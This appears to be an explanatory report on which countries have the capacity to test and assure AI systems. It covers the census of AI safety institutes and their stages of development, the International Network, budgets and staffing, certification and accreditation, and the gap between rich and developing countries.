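# Which Countries Can Check That AI Is Safe: The Uneven Spread of AI Safety Institutes, Testing Capacity and Standards Bodies

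## What AI assurance is and who carries it out

AI assurance means finding out whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result. The term comes from accountancy. The work can include testing a model, auditing a product already in use, or certifying that a company manages its AI competently. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides it into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating what the measurements imply about risk, and communicating the findings. Communication matters because other people can't use test results that a laboratory keeps to itself.

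Most AI assurance work is done in rich countries, though people use AI all over the world. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias notes that India and Brazil send ChatGPT more visitors than any other country except the United States. Yet practitioners have developed their methods mainly in and for advanced economies, and mainly in English. Dias drew on desk research and interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Most of them said that the phrase "AI assurance" is little used in the Global South, where similar work goes by names such as "responsible AI" or "AI compliance". A search for the phrase will therefore miss some of the work done there.

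### One chatbot and the people who could check it

Suppose a company in California trains a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and a software firm uses it to build a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. Clinics in Leeds, Nairobi and Asunción, the capital of Paraguay, put the chatbot on their websites, and patients write to it in English, Swahili, and a mixture of Spanish and Guaraní. Because the model is the trained program and the system is the whole product that patients use, testing one does not test the other.

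The developer's own staff are the first to test a model. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model fail or misbehave. They know the model better than anyone else and have the freest access to it, but the developer also wants to sell it. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, said that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies and that outsiders had no way to verify the results.

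A government may test the model next. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body, whatever its official name, that tests advanced models and develops methods for testing them. To test a model before its public release, the institute needs the developer to grant it pre-release access. The US centre, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST's May 2026 press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, announced access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model itself can do. These testers concentrate on national security risks, such as whether a model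 will help with a cyberattack, and not on everyday uses, such as whether it gives the right dose of paracetamol in Guaraní.

The company itself can be inspected separately. A standard is an agreed written specification, and certification is an independent body's confirmation that an organisation or product meets one. A certifier could assess the Californian developer against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how organisations manage AI, by checking who is responsible for what and how staff identify and record risks. The company could earn that certificate honestly and still supply a model that gets doses wrong, because the certifier examined the company's management and not the chatbot's answers.

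Once the clinics are using the chatbot, an auditor can examine how it works there. An audit is an independent, documented examination of a specific system. It is a second-party audit if a client or funder of the system commissions it, and a third-party audit if outsiders carry it out on their own initiative. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "third-party" more broadly, for any outside provider, including a firm that the developer pays. The UK government's 2024 guide gives the example of a company that has built a tool to sift job applicants. An auditor obtains the company's data and access to the tool, measures whom it passes, and finds that it favours people who live in a certain area. Since home address can track ethnicity, age or disability, the tool may be discriminating without using any of them. In Asunción, an auditor could similarly compare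 the chatbot's answers in Guaraní with its answers in Spanish. The auditor would need cooperation, but according to the roadmap, companies often withhold information for fear of exposing commercial secrets.

If a patient comes to harm, a health or data protection authority may have the legal power to demand records, order changes or impose a fine, which none of the others has. That power is weaker when the records are held abroad. Dias points to the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which bars American companies from giving personal communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless a legal assistance treaty or a special data-sharing agreement is in place. An investigator in Nairobi or Asunción could therefore be entitled under local law to see the chat logs and still not get them.

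Some of these checks help people far from where they are done. If the developer or a government institute finds a fault in the model before release, and the developer repairs it, patients in all three cities benefit, including those in Paraguay, whose government had no part in the test. An audit in Leeds helps patients in Asunción much less because it covers what Leeds patients ask, in English, within a British health service, so somebody has to repeat the work in each new place.

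### Who does which job

The United Kingdom has all the bodies involved, which makes it a convenient illustration.

| Body | Its job | British example |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Tests advanced models and develops test methods | AI Security Institute |
| Standards body | Brings experts and industry together to agree standards | British Standards Institution (BSI) |
| Certifier | Checks organisations or products against a standard | Firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 |
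| Accreditation body | Checks that certifiers are competent | United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) |
| Private auditor | Examines a particular system, usually for a client | BSI's algorithm auditing service |
| Regulator | Sets and enforces rules in its own field | Information Commissioner's Office |

Newcomers tend to confuse certification with accreditation. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but leaves certification to separate certifiers. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier is competent. It is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it may still be reputable, so the number of certifiers in a country can differ considerably from the number of accredited ones. Accreditation bodies also recognise one another's work, so a certificate from one country can be accepted in another. Since January 2026 they have done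 this through a single organisation, Global ACI. UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* gives its reach as 142 countries. That figure covers accreditation for laboratories, inspectors and certifiers of every kind, so it does not show how many countries can accredit anybody for AI.

A country that has one of these bodies may well lack the others, because an institute needs machine-learning researchers and the trust of developers, a certifier needs trained assessors and paying customers, and a regulator needs a law. Even Britain has developed them unevenly. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's assurance market. At that date, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of personal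 skill in AI assurance. The government described the quality of what the market sells as unclear. It also noted that its own institute deals with security risks from advanced AI, not with assurance across the whole supply chain. In many developing countries, certification bodies have neither the funds nor the staff to add AI to their work, according to one of Dias's interviewees.

AI safety institutes usually don't act as regulators. The UK government stated in its institute's founding paper that the institute would not regulate, designate any system as "safe", or take responsibility for release decisions. The European Union's AI Office is the exception. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* explains that the office evaluates models as an institute does, but can also investigate breaches of the EU's AI Act and ask a developer for corrective action.

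### How the institutes began and why they changed their names

The institutes date from November 2023, when the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It argued that a public testing body was needed because companies should not be the only ones to check their own products, and because some tests, such as those on weapons, need secret knowledge that only governments hold. Britain and the United States announced institutes that month, and others followed.

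The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session on testing at the Bletchley summit, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies as participants. None of the countries was in Africa or Latin America. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026) lists the ten members of the International Network, the group of institutes and governments that began at the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and first met that November. All of them except Kenya had taken part in the Bletchley session.

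The word "safety" then began to disappear. In February 2025 British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the focus all along. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2023 founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things it would probably test for. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops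 focus on bias in AI* that a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed. The documents support him, at least on the institute's stated remit.

The United States renamed its institute for a different reason. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed the US AI Safety Institute's name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The background to this second change is a September 2026 executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains. The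 centre's name may matter less than what it does with its results. In November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* described a body that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, which leaves the public without the communication that makes up half of assurance.

The International Network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A count of institutes with "safety" in their names would now leave out the British and American ones, as well as the EU's AI Office, which never had the word in its name.

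### Which countries count as developing

Comparisons between rich and poor countries depend on how countries are classified. The World Bank sorts economies by national income per person into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income, and revises the list every year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) divides countries into advanced economies and "emerging market and developing" economies, using judgement rather than a fixed threshold. "Global South" has no official list. Dias uses it for the IMF's emerging and developing economies. Other writers define it by membership of the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, or by a shared history of colonial rule.

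Singapore shows how the choice of classification can change the count of developing countries. The World Bank classes it as a high-income country and the IMF as an advanced economy, but it also belongs to the Group of 77. Using the IMF's list, Dias finds one developing country in the International Network, Kenya. Counting by Group of 77 membership adds Singapore, which doubles the Global South's share of the Network. A count by region also misleads, because Southeast Asia has a member in the Network but fewer than one in a hundred Southeast Asians live in Singapore. The IMF classes China as an emerging economy, even though it has far more computing power for AI than most advanced economies.

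### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have measured the unevenness in several ways. The simplest, counting institutes, shows where governments have set up offices but not whether those offices have ever tested a model. Budgets, staff numbers and access agreements give a better indication of that. Membership records of standards committees show who had a seat, but not whose arguments prevailed. In readiness assessments, officials and consultants judge how well prepared a country is, largely from its laws, strategies and institutions, but the country may have no one to enforce those laws.

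Audits and interviews with auditors show what went wrong in particular systems and what the auditors lacked. They are a poor guide to how common such failures are, because nobody picks the cases at random. The best evidence on how models behave comes from controlled tests, in which researchers put the same dangerous request to a model in many languages and compare the replies. Whether a gap in one country endangers people in another is partly a theoretical question about how risks and protections cross borders. The only direct evidence on whether outside help can close the gaps is the record of training schemes, joint tests and new institutes.

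## Which countries have an AI safety institute

The International Network, in which government testing bodies compare methods, has ten members: nine countries and the European Union. France is both a member itself and part of the EU, so the EU's seat adds 26 countries, for a total of 35 of the UN's 193 member states. About 14 per cent of the world's people live in those 35 countries. Kenya is the only one of Africa's 54 countries with a seat, and no country in Latin America or South Asia has one.

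Membership is only a rough guide to which countries can test a model. Kenya is a member, but its government has not publicly named an institute. Germany opened an institute in August 2026 but is represented only through the EU's membership. China, which develops some of the world's strongest models, is not a member. A better count would list the bodies themselves and how developed each one is.

### The census

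The table below places each institute at the furthest of four stages that public evidence supports. An institute is "announced" when a government has promised it, and "formally set up" when the government has created or launched it. It is "staffed" once identifiable people do technical work for it, even if they are on loan from other agencies. It has "published" once it has released, under its own name, an evaluation of a named model.

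Joint tests don't count towards "published", because a report signed by several governments doesn't show what any one of them could do alone. Counting them would move most Network members to that stage. The number of bodies that have published is a minimum, because a short technical report in Japanese or Korean is easy to overlook. Institutes also keep some results private, so a body marked "staffed" may have tested many models. A dagger marks members of the Network.

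| Region | Country | Body | Date set up | Stage reached | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | United Kingdom † | AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Published | Tests advanced models for security risks |
| Europe | European Union † | AI Office | Early 2024 | Staffed | Evaluates general-purpose models and enforces the AI Act's rules on them |
| Europe | France † | INESIA | January 2025 | Staffed | Coordinates evaluation by existing state bodies |
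| Europe | Germany | AISI Deutschland | August 2026 | Staffed | Assesses risks from advanced models for the federal government |
| North America | United States † | CAISI, since renamed | November 2023 | Published | Tests models for national security risks and writes voluntary guidelines |
| North America | Canada † | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Staffed | Research and guidance on evaluation |
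| East Asia | Japan † | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Staffed | Evaluation guidance and coordination between ministries |
| East Asia | South Korea † | Korean AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Staffed | Risk evaluation and research |
| East Asia | China | CnAISDA | February 2025 | Formally set up | Represents Chinese institutions in safety talks abroad |
| Southeast Asia | Singapore † | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Staffed | Develops ways to test models and whole systems |
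| Southeast Asia | Malaysia | Malaysian AI Safety Institute | Not yet (announced July 2026) | Announced | Planned: safety assessments and red teaming |
| South Asia | India | Indian AI Safety Institute | Not yet (announced January 2025) | Announced | Planned: a hub linking the ministry, companies and research institutions |
| Oceania | Australia † | Australian AI Safety Institute | First half of 2026 (announced November 2025) | Staffed | Tests models and advises regulators |
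| Africa | Kenya † | No named institute | None | None | Government officials take part in the Network |
| Middle East | Israel | Unclear | Unclear | Announced at most | Unclear |
| Latin America | Brazil | Planned institute | Not yet (announced February 2025) | Announced | Planned: environmental uses of AI |

Only Britain and the United States clearly reach the last stage. On its website, Britain's AI Security Institute compares the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American centre qualifies because of earlier work, including a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, although it has since stopped publishing.

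The other members' bodies vary in form. France's INESIA pools the work of existing organisations, such as the national cybersecurity agency, without creating a new one. Singapore gave the job to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at a university. South Korea's institute sits inside a state electronics laboratory, and Japan's inside a government agency for information technology. All four governments built on people they already had, which partly explains how they could open an institute within a little over a year of the Bletchley summit.

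### What the Network does

The Network grew out of the Seoul summit in May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to support the development of safety institutes and links between them. The British and American governments date the Network from its first meeting, in San Francisco that November. Members agreed on the new name in San Diego in December 2025 and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government said the change reflected a renewed focus on the science of measurement, to keep up with the technology.

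The American government gives more political reasons for taking part. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI participates to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Those aims are hard to reconcile with ever inviting China, however strong the technical case for including Chinese testers.

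The Network's members exchange methods, run joint tests and write guidance, but the Network has no laboratory and no authority over developers. In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, in which a program gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. They met again in Seoul later that year and completed their first full guidance document, written for outside evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises evaluators to decide what a test is for before they choose a benchmark, and to record the settings under which the model ran, since laboratories that use different settings can't compare their scores. Evaluators should also try to elicit the model's full ability by finding the prompts and tools with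 which it performs best. Otherwise they may judge a model harmless only because the test was poor.

Three members also published advice of their own. Singapore's institute covered testing whole systems instead of models alone, which matters for products such as the medicines chatbot. Canada's advised evaluators to be open about their methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions on biological weapons. The French body advised evaluators who are short of time, computing power and expertise to settle first which decision a test will inform. They should then start with tests that need few resources and go deeper only if those find something. This is probably the Network's most useful output for a poorer country, which can read it without being a member.

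*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, gives a more ambitious picture of the Network. It lists four projects, including a global database of AI incidents and a training programme to help developing regions found institutes. The British and American announcements from December 2025 to mid-2026 mention neither. It would be unwise to count on these projects until a member government documents them.

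### Why published counts disagree

NIST describes the Network as government bodies from "ten countries", but the ten members are nine countries and the EU. Some publications give eleven members, probably because the Seoul statement had eleven signatories, including the EU. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become separate members of the Network, while Kenya joined without having signed.

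*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) claims that ten other countries have set up bodies like Britain's, which may reflect a similar mistake. It links the figure to the British government's announcement of the Seoul agreement, which recorded what governments intended to do in 2024. The figure is now nearly right, but by coincidence. Nine countries besides Britain have formally set up a body, and the EU's office brings the total to ten.

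A New York Times article, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, wrongly named India among the countries that had formed institutes by May 2026. The Indian government was then only advertising for a director. The article also omitted South Korea, which had had an institute for a year and a half. Other lists deliberately include planned institutes alongside working ones. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at a Delhi law university, maps "existing and upcoming" institutes in eleven jurisdictions. Anyone who reads it as a count of working institutes will wrongly include India and Brazil and miss South Korea and Australia.

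### Australia and Kenya, two members that joined without an institute

Australia was a founding member of the Network in November 2024 but had no institute until more than a year later. The ministers Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton announced one in November 2025, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. In a July 2026 speech in Sydney, *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton said the institute was operating under Kate Conroy, with staff who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind, and that it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. Agreements signed in May 2026 with the British and Canadian institutes gave it their test methods.

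Charlton is the minister responsible for the institute, and the speech doesn't mention any specific model that it tested. The testing reports listed by Australia's AI Safety Institute cover joint exercises with other members, which examined how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or commit fraud. The institute therefore counts as staffed but not yet as having published. It has two research projects under way. One, with the non-profit Gradient Institute, is on what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, even if each follows its own rules. The other, led by the national science agency CSIRO, is on how people can check that highly capable systems do what their makers intended.

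Kenya joined at the same time as Australia but has no comparable body. Its main public representative on AI safety is Philip Thigo, a diplomat who serves as the president's special envoy on technology. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* reported that in September 2026 Thigo was working with Australia, Britain and others on a declaration about AI safety, with particular attention to children. That month the government also signed a joint declaration with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration* lists safety and evaluation among the subjects of that declaration, along with skills, education and health care, and names the foreign ministry's top official among those who arranged it. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, reports no money or computing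 power attached to the deal.

Kenya has also not finished the laws and policies that might give a testing body its mandate. An official in the government's ICT security directorate described the national AI policy as a draft awaiting validation, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy*. Ministers had not yet approved it, and public consultation would follow their approval.

Kenya has a seat in the Network, but it has no publicly identified testing team and no known published evaluation under its own name. Kenyans have contributed to the Network's joint tests, and the seat lets the government learn how other members work and object when a method ignores African conditions. No other African government has these advantages. But a Kenyan ministry that wanted to know whether a new model was safe to use in its hospitals would still have to ask somebody abroad.

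### Germany

The German government took more than two years to act on the promise it made in Seoul. On 8 June 2026, its National Security Council decided to create an institute. AISI Deutschland started work in Berlin on 31 August without a photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). Two existing agencies make up its core. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles "security", meaning attacks on AI systems and their misuse. The Federal Network Agency handles "safety", meaning unintended failures, such as a medical AI that overlooks a tumour. Staff at the two agencies are already examining leading models for hacking ability and for signs that people could lose control of them, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026).

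This arrangement was quick to set up, but it may discourage developers from cooperating. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, point out that both agencies are also regulators. A company that lends the institute an unreleased model might fear that the Network Agency would use what it learned to ask the European Commission to take action against the company. The government has described the institute as non-regulatory. Pralle and colleagues would go further and have it share only general findings with the regulators, never confidential details about one developer. They also suggest turning the institute into a state-owned company, which could pay specialists more than civil service rates. The government has not decided on a permanent legal form.

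Germany wants an institute even though the EU already has the AI Office because, according to Pralle and colleagues, national security remains each member state's responsibility. The Office supervises developers under the AI Act, which defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole. A threat to one country's power grid or army may not fit that definition.

The same argument weakens the claim that the EU's seat "covers" 26 further countries. Latvia, for example, has no national testers and is covered only in the sense that EU-wide enforcement applies there. Latvians benefit when the Office makes a developer fix a dangerous model, but it is not the Office's job to advise the Latvian government on how a hostile state might use that model against Latvia.

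### China

China's entry is the hardest to classify. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025, just before the Paris AI summit. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the safety institutes. A note added to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an earlier survey of Chinese bodies that did similar work, describes it as a network of several existing Chinese institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* found that, when CnAISDA was new, it presented itself as China's representative in dialogue with research institutions abroad and had a website only in English. It therefore presumably did not expect to test models for Chinese ministries.

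It was still active in July 2026, when it ran a closed workshop in Shanghai on evaluating frontier models and protecting critical infrastructure (Tsinghua University, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The state is also pursuing testing by other routes. That same month, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started to build a benchmark for AI models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and invented answers.

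Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight ministries, agencies and armed services with a stake in AI safety, alongside networks such as CnAISDA, and concludes that Beijing still has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. It finds authority in Washington fragmented too. On this evidence, China has formally set up CnAISDA as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Chinese institutions employ people who can test models, but it is doubtful that they do so for CnAISDA. Someone who counts the staff of CnAISDA's member institutions as its own, as one does with France's INESIA, could reasonably place China one stage higher.

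### India, Malaysia and the other announcements

India's institute has been at the announced stage for almost two years. The electronics and IT ministry promised it in January 2025, with a hub in the ministry and "spokes" in companies and research institutions across the country. The ministry advertised for a director in May 2026. On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, still referred to the institute's formal establishment as a future event (Ayush, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026). Mint's *AI governance* (2026), a November review of the past year's progress, records two new bodies, a group to coordinate ministries and a committee of experts to advise them. Both were created in April, and neither is a testing body.

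In the Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, policy researcher Rudra Chaudhuri writes that no Indian organisation, public or private, exists solely to test the models that reach Indian users and publish independent assessments. Officials and executives keep asking whether a given model works in Indian languages and is safe by Indian standards, but nobody is responsible for answering them. Army officers ask similar questions about military uses. India also takes part in most of the forums where governments discuss AI rules, but Chaudhuri thinks it will have little influence there without test results to support its positions.

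Shrivastava counted 13 projects under way in the mission's programme for safe and trusted AI, and Chaudhuri mentions work on Indian benchmarks. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur who spoke at the same event as Shrivastava, said India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Both accounts can be true if the projects have not yet produced results. India lacks an institution that would use those results to test each new model and tell the public what it found.

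Malaysia's government announced its institute in July 2026, together with a five-year AI plan and a new state company, AI Malaysia Berhad, to carry it out. The institute is to assess AI systems, conduct red teaming, train specialists and help write standards, and ministers hope Malaysia will become a regional hub for this work. The company is also supposed to act as the national "AI Security Institute", and it is not yet clear how the two will divide the work. If the institute opens, it will be the second in Southeast Asia, after the one in Singapore, which has about a sixth of Malaysia's population.

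The evidence for Brazil and Israel is weaker. Kore and Dhawan put both in a "second wave" of institutes in 2025. They say Brazil used the Paris summit that February to announce an institute for environmental applications of AI, which is a different task from testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. They give no details about Israel. Their list also included Germany more than a year before the German government had decided anything, so inclusion is weak evidence that an institute exists. No Gulf state appears among the Centre for Communication Governance's eleven jurisdictions or on the New York Times list, although several are investing heavily in AI. In Africa, Eswatini launched an AI centre in October 2026, but Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* describes it as working on standards.

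### How the total changes with the definition

| What counts | Countries with their own body | With the rest of the EU added | Share of world population, EU included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or further | 14 | 39 | 52% |
| Formally set up or further | 10 | 35 | 31% |
| Staffed or further | 9 | 34 | 14% |
| Published an evaluation | 2 | 2 | 5% |

The shares use rounded population estimates for 2025: about 8.2 billion people in the world, 450 million in the EU, 347 million in the United States, 1.42 billion in China and 1.46 billion in India. Kenya is not in any row because it has a seat in the Network but no body of its own. The table lists 35 countries with a formally established body, which matches the number in the Network only by coincidence, since the table's 35 include China instead of Kenya.

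The first three rows include almost the same number of countries but very different shares of the world's population, and India and China account for nearly all of the difference. India makes up most of the fall from 52 to 31 per cent, and China all of the fall from 31 to 14. Counting every announced institute therefore supports the claim that institutes serve half of humanity, while counting only those with staff lowers the share to one person in seven. The second figure is better for most purposes, because an institute that has only been announced can't test anything. It is also the more likely to change sharply, because it will more than double when India's institute hires its first researchers, even though that adds only one country to the list.

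Without the EU rule, nine of 193 countries have a staffed body of their own, and about a tenth of the world's population lives in them. The World Bank classes all nine as high-income. China is the only low- or middle-income country that arguably has such a body.

### What the census misses

Germany shows how far an official count can differ from what a country is able to do. Before June 2026 it would have scored zero for a national institute. But the BSI was already doing this kind of work, as Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung schafft Sicherheitsinstitut für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) noted when the government announced its decision. Three months later Germany counted as staffed, largely because of people in the same agencies as before. Other countries with a capable cyber agency or a strong university laboratory may be in the position Germany was in before June 2026. Israel is a plausible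 case, as are some countries not in the table.

The census can also overstate a country's capacity, because an institute may be unable to examine the models that matter. The British institute has far more money and staff than most, but, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and it depends on developers' goodwill. Pralle and colleagues expect Germany to rely heavily on what partner institutes choose to share until its own is fully built. A smaller country whose institute has only a handful of staff will rely on others even more, yet the census will count it the same as Japan.

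Having an institute also doesn't mean that anyone is examining the harms people in that country face. The Centre for Communication Governance warns that a new institute in the Global South may copy older ones just as those are turning away from problems such as bias, which are serious in its own country. Liz Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, makes a related complaint in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). Orembo separates the risks of a model, such as help with a biological weapon, from the risks of its deployment, such as a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers. An institute like Britain's would fill Kenya's empty row in the table, but it would not examine that credit-scoring system.

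## Money, staff, computing power and access to models

Countries with staffed AI safety institutes can still learn very different amounts about a model. Testers need money, specialists and computing power, and they also need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. Having some of these doesn't guarantee the rest. Britain's AI Security Institute has several times the budget of its American counterpart, yet in September 2026 a leading developer gave its new model to American organisations and left out the British testers.

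### Budgets and staff

Published comparisons of the institutes' budgets contradict one another. In Dias's figures for 2025, the American institute has the largest allocation at $82 million, followed by the British one at $65 million, the EU's AI Office at $51 million and Canada's institute at $36.5 million. Dias also lists roughly $7 million for AI trust and safety in Brazil and $2 million in India. But a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in May 2026 gives the American centre about $10 million for the year and the British institute £360 million in total.

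The American figures differ because NIST, the centre's parent agency, requested $82 million and Congress granted $10 million. Dias's endnote cites the fiscal 2025 budget that NIST submitted to Congress. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, so in 2025 it got about an eighth of the request. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of about $15 million for 2026 because the centre is also spending a $10 million federal loan over two years.

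The British £360 million covers several years. GrantForward, a directory of research grants, lists £100 million in initial funding, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports another £240 million from the government's June 2025 spending plans. Together they would account for all but £20 million of the total. According to Highways Magazine, the £240 million belongs to an AI programme that runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30, so it averages £60 million a year. That is close to the £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year that the AI Security Institute gives on its website. Dias's $65 million comes from an October 2024 paper and is probably out of date.

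These annual figures explain the ratios reported in the press. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, or roughly $10 million against $88 million. Transformer's "almost six times" compares the same British figure with an American budget of $15 million.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the British institute. The chancellor repeated the figure in the Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Neither source gives a period for the spending. If the Treasury spread the money evenly over the three financial years left in the current spending plan, it would add £40 million a year.

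The table converts pounds to dollars at about 75 pence to the dollar, the rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

| Body or country | Amount | Period | What the figure covers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m ($88m) | Each financial year | The whole institute | More than 100 technical staff |
| UK AI Security Institute, new money | £120m ($161m) | Announced October 2026, period not given | An addition to the institute's funding | Unclear |
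| US centre (CAISI, since renamed) | $10m, or about $15m with the loan | 2026 | Money from Congress, with or without half of the loan | Less than a third of the British institute's |
| EU AI Office | $51m | Listed for 2025, from a 2024 paper | Unclear | Unclear |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $36.5m | Listed for 2025, but probably five years | The institute | Unclear |
| Brazil | About $7m | Initial allocation | AI trust and safety in general | No working institute |
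| India | About $2m | Initial allocation | AI trust and safety in general | Institute announced, but not formally set up by October 2026 |

The lower half of the table is much less reliable than the upper half. The Canadian sum matches the C$50 million that Canada's government promised its institute over five years. If it is the same money, it comes to about $7 million a year. The Brazilian and Indian sums don't fund institutes, so dividing Britain's budget by India's gives a large ratio that means little.

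The American centre's yearly grant is closer to Brazil's allocation than to Britain's budget. Money for public testing is scarce in most rich countries too, with Britain the exception. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill that would give the American centre $20 million a year, told a House hearing that it needs closer to $100 million, slightly more than Britain's current budget.

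An institute needs much of its money to pay staff. Britain's institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the British science and technology department. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Indian Express. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same House hearing that the American government struggles to hire testers who could easily earn more in industry. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that the German IT trade association Bitkom wants the country's new institute to pay outside the civil service scales.

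Paying 100 British testers the maximum salary would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the institute's annual budget. India's $2 million would pay for about ten people at that rate. Indian salaries are lower, but people who can do this work can move abroad. Dias describes a persistent drain of skilled professionals from developing countries to better-paid jobs in rich ones.

### What a test costs

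Testing a model requires people to design the test and check its results. A closed model runs on its developer's machines, and the developer charges testers for each question. Testers who run an open-weight model themselves have to own or rent the chips.

Stanford University researchers first published HELM, a broad comparison of language models, in 2022, and the money and computing power it required are unusually well documented. They tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task and scored them on seven qualities, including accuracy, bias and toxicity. According to Dias, this took 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. Access to the closed models cost $38,001. Running the open models took about 19,500 hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, which is equivalent to running a single GPU for more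 than two years.

That bill would be much lower today, because the cost of a given level of model performance has fallen steeply since then. If it fell tenfold every year, for example, the $38,001 would fall to about $3,800 after one year and $380 after two.

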